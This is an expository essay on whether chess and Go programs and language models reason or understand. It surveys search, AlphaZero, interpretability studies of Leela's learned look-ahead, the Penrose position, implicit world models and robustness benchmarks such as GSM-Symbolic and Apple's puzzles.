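An endgame table stores the right move for every chess position with a given small number of pieces. Programmers compute it by working backwards from all the checkmates. They find the positions from which a player can force one, and continue until they have classified every position as a win, a draw or a loss. A program with the table looks up the position on the board and plays the stored move.

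In the positions it covers, such a program never turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss, and no opponent can trick it into doing so. But it doesn't meet even the weak definition of reasoning, because it takes no steps between finding the position in its table and playing the move. The computer that built the table went through steps that each depended on the results of earlier ones, but it finished before the game began. A program can therefore play perfectly without reasoning during the game, if the work has been done in advance and the table is small enough to store.

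A classical search program passes the weak test easily. In the earlier example, move B already guaranteed 0, so the program rejected move A as soon as it found the reply worth −5. If that reply had been worth +2, the program would have checked the remaining reply, worth +3, and chosen A. A human player rejects a move in the same way when they think, "That loses a rook, and I already have a safe draw."

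Minimax draws the correct conclusion from the numbers at the bottom of the tree, but if those numbers are wrong, it can choose a bad move even though every step is valid. Reasoning well from false premises is still reasoning, so a program can pass the weak test and still make mistakes.

### AlphaZero's search and imagined scenarios

AlphaZero with Monte Carlo tree search also passes, because the result of each visit affects which line the next one explores. These steps support its choice of move less firmly than the steps in minimax do. Once a classical program has found a refutation, its evaluations are enough to rule the move out, whereas a good average only makes it likely that a move is good. People also reason from incomplete evidence, so this is no reason to deny that AlphaZero reasons.

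Halina's *Insightful artificial intelligence* (2021) compares AlphaGo's search with how animals solve problems by insight. Psychologists have tested ravens with food hanging on a long string from a perch. To reach the food, the bird must pull up some string, stand on the slack and pull again, several times. Some birds manage this on the first trial, and one explanation is that they ran through the actions in their heads beforehand.

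Halina argues that AlphaGo's search resembles this way of trying out scenarios in the mind. The program simulates games before it makes a real move, and it can drop a move it was considering if the simulated games go badly. The bonus for rarely visited moves also lets it explore lines that its policy network would not recommend, so it is not restricted to what worked in training.

Researchers have to guess from an animal's behaviour whether it is simulating the results of its actions. A crow called Betty became famous for bending a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food, apparently by working out what a hook would do. Researchers later found that wild crows of her species make hooked tools anyway, so she may have been following a natural routine. This difficulty hardly arises for AlphaGo, because the simulation is in its code. The only open question is whether that simulation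 deserves comparison with animal reasoning.

Halina does not think that AlphaGo has insight in the full sense, because insight also draws on general knowledge, such as the knowledge of rigid objects that lets a person use a box of tacks as a shelf for a candle. AlphaGo's model of the world covers only Go on a 19-by-19 board under one set of rules. Tibetan Go, for instance, gives extra points to a player who holds all four corners. Human players can adjust to that rule, but AlphaGo could not play this version successfully. This seriously limits AlphaGo's intelligence, but it is only a weak objection to saying that AlphaGo reasons about Go, since someone who could reason only about chess would still be reasoning when they played it.

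### Chess without search

A program that plays chess well without any search is a harder case. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues built one at Google DeepMind for *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They took 10 million games from the chess website Lichess and had Stockfish rate every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each, which produced 15.3 billion ratings. They then trained a network with 270 million weights to predict Stockfish's rating from the position and the move. The network is a transformer, the type that language models use. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the best predicted result, without calculating the opponent's possible replies.

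The program reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, where it had to find every move of the solution. Memorization cannot explain these results, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, and almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before.

Against other programs, the network's rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that humans resign lost games while programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The network also had trouble finishing games. When several moves looked completely winning, it could switch between plans without carrying any out, so the team let Stockfish choose among its top moves in such positions. The network also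 seems to depend on familiar positions. According to *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), its play falls towards amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares.

Search still improves play a great deal. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament between programs, Leela's network scored 2418 when it chose the move leading to the best-looking position, and 2858 when it used 400 visits of search. The leading engines all search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela in April 2026. These ratings are on a different scale from Lichess's.

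The searchless network may succeed because it has learned an enormous number of patterns that usually indicate a good move, or because it works through future moves internally as it computes from layer to layer. Ruoss and colleagues found that small test networks with eight or more layers solved about 80% of puzzles, while networks of the same size with only two or four layers solved 55% or fewer. This fits the idea that the network needs successive steps, but extra layers also help a network recognise complicated patterns, so the result does little to show which explanation is right. Researchers have to examine the network's internal computations to find out.

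### Look-ahead inside Leela's network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, did this with Leela's policy network, switching off the search program around it. Without search, the network still plays at over 2600 on Lichess. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights that keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. Each layer updates these lists, partly through components called attention heads, which copy information from one square's list to another's. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, credit this square-by-square design with adding more than 100 rating points to Leela and bringing it tournament victories over Stockfish. The design also makes the network unusually easy to study, because information about a move tends to be stored in the list for the square where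 the piece will land.

To find positions that call for looking ahead, the team started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network failed. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If a network looks ahead, its internal numbers should contain information about h4 while it is still choosing the knight move.

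To find out, the researchers made a copy of each position with a change, such as one piece removed. They selected changes that altered Leela's top move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original position, but replaced the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the altered position. If Leela's confidence in the right move fell sharply, the original numbers must have held information Leela used to choose that move.

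They measured confidence in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the right move. Replacing the numbers on the landing square of the follow-up move (h4 in the example) in one of the later layers reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The researchers compared this with the other squares, except the altered square and the landing square of the immediate move, where large effects are unsurprising. Replacing the numbers on even the most influential of these other squares in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to about 37%.

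The researchers also traced how the information travels. In one attention head, a table of 4,096 numbers controls how much information each square receives from every other. The researchers set to zero only the number that controls the flow from the landing square of the follow-up move to that of the immediate move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this cut the log odds by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 numbers together had a much smaller effect. The researchers also found heads that follow the movements of particular pieces, including 29 for the rook. They stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the follow-up square, so the network could not use information about what the piece would do there. The log odds then fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested.

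Finally, they used a probe, a small separate model trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. It identified the landing square of the follow-up move 92% of the time, compared with 15% when the researchers trained it on a network with random weights. The probe shows only that this information is present in the network, but the interventions show that Leela also uses it.

Together these results meet the test that the weak definition suggests, because the network has an intermediate result about a future move, and changing that result changes its choice. But the results cover only hard tactical puzzles that Leela got right. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and they do not know exactly how it looks ahead. Interfering with the opponent's reply did not have a comparable effect, which is odd for a look-ahead process, though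 they suggest that the reply may usually be obvious in these puzzles.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, counting both sides' moves. The fifth move often affected the network's choice. The seventh was close to the limit of the network's look-ahead, and a probe could read it only poorly, though better than from a random network. In positions with two roughly equally good moves, disturbing the follow-up square of one line often made the network more likely to start the other, which suggests that it weighs alternatives. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied another of Leela's networks and found that it handles its candidate moves largely in parallel, whereas a classical program examines them one after another.

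Cruz leaves open whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The attention head that was most important in the earlier experiments matters mainly when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the next move lands elsewhere, especially if checkmate follows. Other types of position rely on other heads, or on none that stands out. The weak definition can apply in either case, since a learned pattern that operates on future moves can still be a step in reasoning. But the difference affects how far the ability extends. Minimax applies the same rule to any legal position, while a network's learned look-ahead may work only in positions that resemble those it trained on.

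### Correct solutions that later layers override

A network can also look ahead correctly and then play a different move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) traced how the same Leela network's preferred move changed from layer to layer. At each layer, they switched off the contributions of all later layers and recorded the move the network would then play. In many puzzles that the network failed, the right move ranked first at some middle layer but not at the end. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", nearly half of which end in checkmate.

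To check whether the look-ahead had broken down, the researchers first repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on the forgotten puzzles. They found much the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects. A probe could still read the follow-up move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. In one forgotten puzzle, cutting the single attention number reduced the right move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so most of the small probability the network still gave that move came from looking ahead.

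The solutions to these puzzles are mostly aggressive, and 87.3% involve a sacrifice. In about two-thirds of cases the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers increasingly favour moves that keep the player's own king safe and limit the opponent's threats. To test whether this preference caused the failures, they adjusted numbers near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

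This is good evidence that caution causes many of the failures, but the adjustment did more than recover moves that an earlier layer had ranked first. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network also solved about a third of those in which no layer had ranked the right move first. The adjustment made the network more aggressive, which helps in puzzles because the winning move is often a sacrifice. The network solved 519 puzzles that it had failed before, but failed 129 that it had solved. In ordinary play, the last layer helps greatly. The network's rating in the researchers' tournament was 1670 without that layer and 2268 with it.

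The override might even be sensible. A sacrifice that doesn't work usually loses the game, and a network with only 15 layers can't check its calculation thoroughly, so it could be right to rely on general experience over a calculation that might be wrong. But in 97% of forgotten puzzles, the network's own estimate of the winning chances was higher after the right move than after the move it chose. That estimate, though, comes from running the network again on the position after each move, so it wasn't available when the network chose.

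Sandmann and colleagues also asked whether training had taught the network the wrong thing. They ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, and on average it put 93.1% of its visits on the right move. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play that move. It apparently learned to prefer safety from ordinary games and carried that preference over to unusual positions where it does harm. Lin and colleagues describe a similar case in the Leela network they studied. In a position with checkmate in one move, the network assigned 28.8% to the checkmate and 35.8% to a pawn capture, and they traced the mistake to excessive weight on a defensive consideration.

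A person can do this too, by working out that a sacrifice wins and then losing their nerve. The person has reasoned, but the choice does not come from the reasoning. The forgotten puzzles therefore make it misleading to ask only whether a system reasons. A system that blunders may still have worked out the right answer internally, and a reasoning process found inside it may not control what it does. Bram Cohen's complaint that Go programs have no way for calculation to correct intuition describes these failures fairly well, at least for a network playing without search. With enough search, the full Leela program recovers the forgotten solutions, although the last layer's output makes it search longer to find them.

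### Which programs count as reasoning

Under the weak definition, classical search and AlphaZero's search are reasoning, and looking up a move in an endgame table is not. A network playing without search may or may not reason. Leela's network does in at least some tactical positions, though it does not always act on the result. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained is similar in design and strength, so Jenner and colleagues think it may also have learned to look ahead. Someone would have to repeat the experiments on that network to find out, because its rating cannot settle the question.

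None of the four meets the taking condition as Boghossian intends it. A classical program treats a reply worth −5 as a reason to reject a move, in McHugh and Way's sense, but it doesn't represent the reply's value as supporting the rejection. Its programmers understood why the rule works, and the program only applies it. Boghossian quotes the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that a robot cannot reason if it has no attitudes about how its own propositions are connected. Such a robot may hold consistent beliefs, but it can't ask itself whether they are consistent and change its mind because of the answer.

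Engineers could add a component that records, for each rejected move, that the refutation justifies the rejection. This probably wouldn't satisfy Boghossian, who requires conscious reasoning by a person. The regress also suggests that storing one more statement would not turn a mere transition into an inference. But Boghossian allows that a simpler, purely causal account may be right for the quick, automatic thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 1, and on his view game programs could do something like that.

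Boghossian also holds that when a conclusion just comes to a fully rational thinker, the thinker asks whether to endorse it and retraces the steps that led to it. Such checks would matter in a game, and a machine could make them without being conscious. Search checks a network's initial evaluation of a move by looking at the play that could follow, but it relies on the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If its evaluations of those positions contain the same error, searching further may not reveal the mistake.

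## Understanding, and whether game programs have it

A program that searches correctly from a faulty evaluation is a little like a student who correctly applies a formula to a problem it does not fit. People say that such a student can calculate but does not understand. Understanding a fact means knowing why it is true, well enough to handle new cases that depend on the same reason. A beginner at Go can memorise that a group with two eyes is safe. If a new rule let the opponent place two stones per turn, a player who understood why two eyes had been enough would realise that a group now needed three.

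Understanding differs from skill, which is the ability to do something well. A cyclist can ride well without knowing why turning the handlebars keeps the bicycle upright. Dennett calls this "competence without comprehension". Understanding also differs from stored knowledge. An endgame table doesn't record why its moves are right, and one small change to the rules would make the whole table unreliable. Reasoning is a process of taking steps, and a person can take valid steps from rules that make no sense to them. An experienced player may see at a glance that a piece is trapped, without working through any steps, and still be able to explain what traps it.

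Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, treat understanding as a matter of degree. They draw on the philosophical idea that understanding means seeing how things are connected, and they describe three levels. At the lowest level, a network has a concept, meaning one internal pattern that responds to the same thing however it is presented. Researchers found such a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to pictures and to descriptions in several languages, and when the researchers strengthened it far beyond its normal range, the model described itself as the bridge. At the middle level, a network connects its concepts into facts and keeps track of how the world changes. At the highest level, it has a single principle that covers many facts, so it no longer needs to store each one separately.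 Networks sometimes reach this level abruptly. They memorise their training examples, seem to learn nothing more for a long time, and then begin to solve new cases, usually as their internal workings become simpler.

In chess, the three levels might be recognising a trapped piece, keeping track of where every piece stands, and grasping why a permanently trapped queen is worth no more than a trapped pawn. Beckmann and Queloz add that a network with some of the higher mechanisms still uses crude shortcuts alongside them. They therefore ask which mechanism does a particular job, rather than whether networks in general understand.

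### Human concepts in AlphaZero's network

AlphaZero is a good program to examine for concepts because it was trained without human games. If its network contains an idea that chess teachers also use, the idea is probably useful for playing chess and doesn't merely reflect how people play.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for such ideas with probes. They started with 100,000 positions from human games. For each one, an ordinary program worked out the value of some concept, such as how safe the king is or how freely the pieces can move. The researchers then gave the position to AlphaZero's network and recorded the 16,384 numbers that one of its layers produced. A probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

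prediction = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄z₁₆₃₈₄ + b

Here each *z* is one of the network's numbers. Training chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* that bring the prediction closest to the concept's true value, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. The formula has to be simple, since a more powerful probe might work out the concept for itself from the positions of the pieces. The researchers then tested the probe on 30,000 new positions and scored it by

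r² = 1 − E / E₀,

where *E* is the probe's squared error and *E₀* is the squared error of someone who always guesses the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than the average scores 0. As a check, they also trained probes on the raw board and on random numbers in place of a concept.

The team repeated this for every layer and for copies of the network saved at different stages of training, to see when each concept appeared. Many concepts became easier to detect starting around step 32,000 of the million training steps, when the program's opening moves were also changing quickly. By step 64,000, a probe on the tenth layer could predict Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position with an r² above 0.75. At first, the numbers of pieces on each side explained most of AlphaZero's own evaluations, and king safety and freedom of movement became important only later. A second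 training run went much the same way. A probe could also detect whether the opponent was threatening immediate checkmate, an early sign that the network had learned to look ahead.

The researchers also examined the probe's biggest mistakes, the positions where it differed most from Stockfish. In all 12 where the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation leaves such captures to the search, whereas AlphaZero's network apparently already accounts for them.

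McGrath and colleagues accept that their method finds correlations, not causes. The numbers a probe relies on might track something that usually accompanies king safety, and the network might not use them for anything. Some concepts, mostly about pawns, never became readable. The results are good evidence that the network sorts positions somewhat as chess players do, which is Beckmann and Queloz's lowest level. They are much weaker evidence on whether it grasps why king safety matters.

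### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people did not already have. They used the network and its search to find directions among the network's internal numbers that corresponded to a plan lasting several moves. They kept a direction only if another program could learn the idea from examples and use it to choose moves, and if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce the direction more accurately than patterns from human games could.

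The researchers tested whether such directions affect play by trying the method on strategic themes that people already know. Pushing the network's numbers along a theme's direction could make it solve more puzzles on that theme. This is causal evidence, which McGrath and colleagues' probes could not provide.

Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, then tried to learn the new ideas. Each first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and its main lines of calculation, but no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%.

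Each grandmaster attempted only 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, so the rise from 38% to 44% is a single puzzle. Together, the four went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24. No comparison group took both tests without the lesson in between, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. But the scoring may also miss some learning, because the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

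In one of the puzzles, AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5, lets a black pawn drive it away by advancing to h6, and then retreats to e3. The grandmaster put the bishop on e3 at once, which is faster but leaves the pawn on h7. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king, and in one critical line that weakness lets White sacrifice the queen and come out ahead. The same sacrifice loses if the pawn is still on h7, so AlphaZero's choice depends on the feature that makes the plan work.

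It is harder to say whether AlphaZero understood the idea or the grandmasters supplied the understanding themselves. People can learn from something that has no understanding, as a student can learn a good deal about the moon from a table of tides. But a tide table covers only harbours that someone has measured, while AlphaZero finds good plans in positions that are new to it. Handling new cases is a large part of what people look for when judging whether a pupil has understood.

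### The Penrose position

The best-known evidence against understanding in chess programs comes from the Penrose Institute, which the mathematician Roger Penrose founded in 2017 to study human consciousness through physics. At its launch, the institute published a chess position that was supposed to defeat computers but not people. ChessBase's *a chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017) reprinted the position with sceptical commentary.

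White has a king and four pawns. Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, but the game is a draw. Black's queen and rooks are stuck among the pawns, and Black's king and pawns can't move either, so only the bishops can move. A bishop always stays on squares of one colour. All three of these are on dark squares, so they can't attack White's pawns, which are all on light ones. White can keep moving the king between light squares until fifty moves have passed without a capture or a pawn move, which makes the game a draw under the rules. White must avoid capturing a rook or moving the most advanced pawn, since either would let Black's pieces out.

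A person can see in a moment that the position is a draw, but the engines of the time could not. Fritz 13 scored Black as almost 32 pawns ahead. Chess.com's *Will This Position Help Understand Human Consciousness?* reports that Stockfish 8 still had Black 28 pawns ahead after five minutes. ChessBase's writer, Frederic Friedel, then tried removing bishops. With two of the three gone, Fritz found the draw within seconds, but with only one gone it did not find it in a reasonable time. This is stronger evidence against understanding than the wrong score, because the reason for the draw is the same with one bishop as with three, and a player who understood it would not need longer. Fritz apparently found the draw by searching all the possibilities, and the extra bishops created too many to search.

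The engines would still have drawn the game. In *Penrose Puzzle*, a forum thread that zenpawn started in 2017, one user posted ten minutes of output from the engine Komodo. Komodo first selected a rook capture, which loses, but within a fraction of a second it switched to a king move, which draws. It ended with the same king move, even though it still scored White 33 pawns behind. Dennett's phrase fits this case well, because an engine only has to rank the options correctly to choose a move, and every alternative was worse.

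Another user, H. G. Muller, objected that the puzzle doesn't show anything about computers in general. Developers build engines to beat other engines, which rarely requires them to recognise such a position. A short routine that checks which piece blocks which would show that only the bishops can ever move, and the rest is trivial to calculate. Muller is right about what computers can do, but he also concedes that the engines of 2017 lacked this understanding, and an engine without it can lose a game. In ChessBase's *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)*, Friedel gives a position where White, already far behind, must sacrifice a bishop and then lock the board by advancing one pawn after another. Engines played a different move and lost.

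Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, tested AlphaZero, after a shortened training run, on the original Penrose position. The network alone evaluated the position as a win for White, while the search evaluated it as a loss. On a set of 53 similar puzzles, the program solved 3.64%, even with a million visits per position. When the researchers started some of its self-play games from these positions, without giving it the solutions, it solved 96.23%. They concluded that the positions are not beyond computation and that AlphaZero had failed because its earlier training included nothing like them.

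When the team trained AlphaZero on a random part of the set and tested it on the rest, it solved 88.24%, but when they trained it on one Penrose position and tested it on the other, it solved 11.76%. A person who understands why one of these positions is a draw can usually explain the next. AlphaZero seems to have learned something general about positions close to its training examples, but much less about the principle that connects them.

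The weakness remained after Stockfish began using a neural network to evaluate positions. The Spectator describes a game from April 2025 in which Leela, playing Black against Stockfish, gave up its queen to build a fortress, a position that the stronger side cannot break into. Stockfish's evaluation did not allow for the fortress, though Leela's did. The game ended in a draw after 132 moves, although Stockfish won the match. This fortress was different from Penrose's, so the game does not show how today's Stockfish would evaluate his position.

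### Networks that learn chess from lists of moves

AlphaZero receives the board as input on every turn, so it doesn't have to track where the pieces are. Other researchers have trained language models on lists of moves alone, without the board or the rules. An internal record of the board, which researchers call an implicit world model, would help such a model predict the next move.

The first well-known evidence came from Othello, a game in which players place discs and turn over any opposing discs caught between two of their own. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of Othello moves and found that probes could read the board from its internal numbers. When they changed those numbers so that the probe read a different board, the network's predictions changed to match. This suggested that the network used this record of the board to make its predictions. Later work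 supported the result with simpler probes, but a 2024 analysis found that the record was fragmented, closer to a set of separate rules of thumb than a single model of the game.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, put chess networks to a harder test. They call a network sound if it predicts a legal move after every legal sequence of moves. Nobody can check every sequence, so they wrote an attacker that looks for one where the network fails. The attacker plays White and always moves legally. For each move it could make, it finds the illegal reply that the network would consider most probable, then plays the move for which that probability is highest. It succeeds if the network ever answers with an illegal move.

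Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 networks, using four training methods on six sets of games. On the usual measure, how often a network predicts a legal move in ordinary test games, those trained on the largest sets scored between 99.75% and 99.98%. Each network then played 1,000 games against each kind of opponent, starting from openings in its own training data. The table shows the share of games in which a network made an illegal move. It covers the six networks trained only to predict the next token, each of which sampled every token from its four most probable ones.

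| Training games | Against random legal moves | Against the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random games | 96.3% | 99.8% |
| 2 million random games | 88.6% | 99.5% |
| 10 million random games | 70.3% | 95.8% |
| 500,000 high-quality games | 95.4% | 99.8% |
| 8 million games played by Stockfish | 32.6% | 78.7% |
| 16 million human games from Lichess | 24.6% | 65.4% |

More training data helped, but no network was sound. When the Lichess network always used its most probable token, the attack succeeded in only about 38% of games, but part of this reliability came from familiar openings. The attack succeeded in 66.7% of games that started with 20 random legal moves, and in 86.4% of those that started with 60. The rules of chess don't change in unfamiliar positions, so a network that had learned the rules themselves should not have become so much worse.

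The networks' errors look different from those of people playing blindfold, who try illegal moves because they lose track of the pieces. Nobody infers from those mistakes that the players don't understand how a bishop moves. In another attack, White chose moves that would make a probe decode the board incorrectly. About four-fifths of the illegal moves that this attack drew from the Lichess network were illegal even on the board the probe decoded. The network held enough of the true position to rule those moves out, but it predicted them anyway. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their networks the record that probes find has no causal role in choosing the next move.

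That conflicts with the Othello experiments, perhaps partly because the methods differed. Balogh and Jelasity's probes read only the last layer, and a network could use its record of the board in an earlier layer. Their networks were also small, with 86 million weights. Still, the result is a reason for caution about probes, which can find an accurate record that the network does not act on. Similarly, Leela's network sometimes finds a winning sacrifice in its middle layers and then plays a quiet move.

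### How much a single gap shows

One of the grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' study solved none of the first 12 puzzles, but nobody would conclude that this grandmaster does not understand chess. If understanding had to be complete, no human player would have any, since even the best keep discovering that they have misjudged some type of position. The same standard should apply to programs. AlphaZero's failure with locked positions shows that it lacked one principle, but its handling of king safety or well-timed bishop moves has to be judged on other evidence.

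A failure counts heavily against the claim that a program understands something if the failure depends on the same thing as the program's successes. Fritz's trouble with the extra bishops is one example. Similarly, some Go programs judge ordinary groups correctly but misjudge ring-shaped ones, even though the same rule of capture applies to both.

Researchers can look for such failures by changing a position in a way that cannot affect its value. For instance, rotating the board 180 degrees does not change the value of a chess position without pawns or castling. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave six language models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 500 pairs of positions related in this way. Even the most consistent model gave evaluations within three pawns of each other for only 10.6% of the pairs, and the models often declared the rotated position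 illegal. Their evaluations depended heavily on how the position was written down.

Specialised chess programs fail such checks too, though they can largely make up for it. Hu and colleagues describe earlier work in which Stockfish and Leela gave different evaluations to equivalent positions. Stockfish became much more consistent when it searched deeper. Search can substitute for understanding when it reaches far enough to find the consequences of a position. It does not reach far enough in the Penrose position, because Black can shuffle the bishops for fifty moves without anything happening.

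On this evidence, "competence without comprehension" is too harsh a description of AlphaZero. It has many of the concepts that chess players use, and some that they had to learn from it. Its grasp of principles is good in places and missing in others, but these gaps do it little harm in ordinary games because the positions that expose them seldom arise.

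## Whether language models reason

Language models are harder to judge than game programs because they write text that looks like reasoning. A model that multiplies 17 by 24 may write two smaller products, 340 and 68, before its answer, 408. It may have added the two products, in which case changing one would have changed the answer. Or the network may have already reached the same correct answer another way, and the model wrote the products because worked solutions usually contain them.

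People who disagree about whether language models reason are often answering different questions. Some ask whether the models get hard problems right. Others ask whether a model's answer depends on a series of steps, either inside the network or in the text it writes. Still others ask whether the text describes those steps accurately. In the weak sense of the word, a model reasons if its answer depends on such steps, even if it misreports them or gets the answer wrong. Correct answers are still evidence of these steps, because it is hard to see how a system could keep solving difficult new problems without them.

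### School problems with new wording

By 2024 the best models solved about 95% of the problems in GSM8K, a public collection of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. Because the collection was popular, models might have learned some of the answers during training. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested this by taking 100 of the problems and generating 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They also made harder versions by adding conditions, and another set by adding a remark that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. They tested 25 models, and the table shows the percentage of problems that four of them each solved.

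| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, with the irrelevant remark that five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. In another, the task is to work out a bill at today's prices, with the irrelevant remark that prices were 10% lower last year. The reasoning model o1-preview took 10% off. Only some models improved when they were shown eight worked versions of the same problem without the remark.

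Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models cannot reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from their training data. The results with new names and numbers only weakly support this conclusion. GPT-4o lost almost no accuracy, and a re-analysis, *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), found a statistically significant effect in only 8 of 20 models. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, which explained some or all of the decline in several cases. Only two models seemed to rely purely on patterns from their training data.

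The irrelevant remarks caused far more mistakes, but those mistakes are not clearly failures to reason. o1-mini worked out that twice 44 is 88, took away 5 to get 83, and added 83 to the other two numbers. Each later step depends on earlier ones. The model went wrong by treating a remark about size as an instruction to subtract, which is a failure to understand the problem. Schoolchildren might make the same mistake, since nearly every number in a school problem matters, but Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test any children.

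Newer models are harder to distract in this way. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 problems, and of the models it tested, only GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, collapsed when the problems contained distracting material. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) used harder problems, from an American mathematics competition, and altered the text in 13 ways, such as distorting its layout. On average, GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, but Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%. Some open models fell to zero on the worst distortions. Reading mangled text is partly a separate skill from solving the problem, so these losses may overstate the weakness in reasoning, but they show that two models of similar strength on ordinary problems can differ greatly on altered ones. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026)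 still found rewordings that made leading models fail, including some by experts who exploited mathematical conventions and unstated assumptions.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 several of the same researchers published a more famous critique, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that can be made longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, and almost always failed with eight, which take 255.

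The researchers also ran the same models without a long chain of thought. The models did as well or better without it on the easiest puzzles and worse on moderately long ones, and both versions scored zero on the longest. As the puzzles approached the length at which a model failed, its chain of thought got shorter, although the model had plenty of room to continue. Even when the instructions included the full solution method, so that the model only had to carry it out, it failed at about the same puzzle length.

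Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Claude Opus largely wrote, and pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the researchers had counted these puzzles as failures by the models. Lawsen also argued that the models stopped early on the Tower of Hanoi because the full list of moves was so long. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

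Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped them from their revised version. Shojaee and colleagues noted that the models already failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Lawsen's argument about length is weaker. Lawsen estimates about ten tokens per move, so Tower of Hanoi with eight disks needs roughly 2,550 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues add that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40, long before the end of the list. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at around eight disks. The same model easily solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes about 200 moves.

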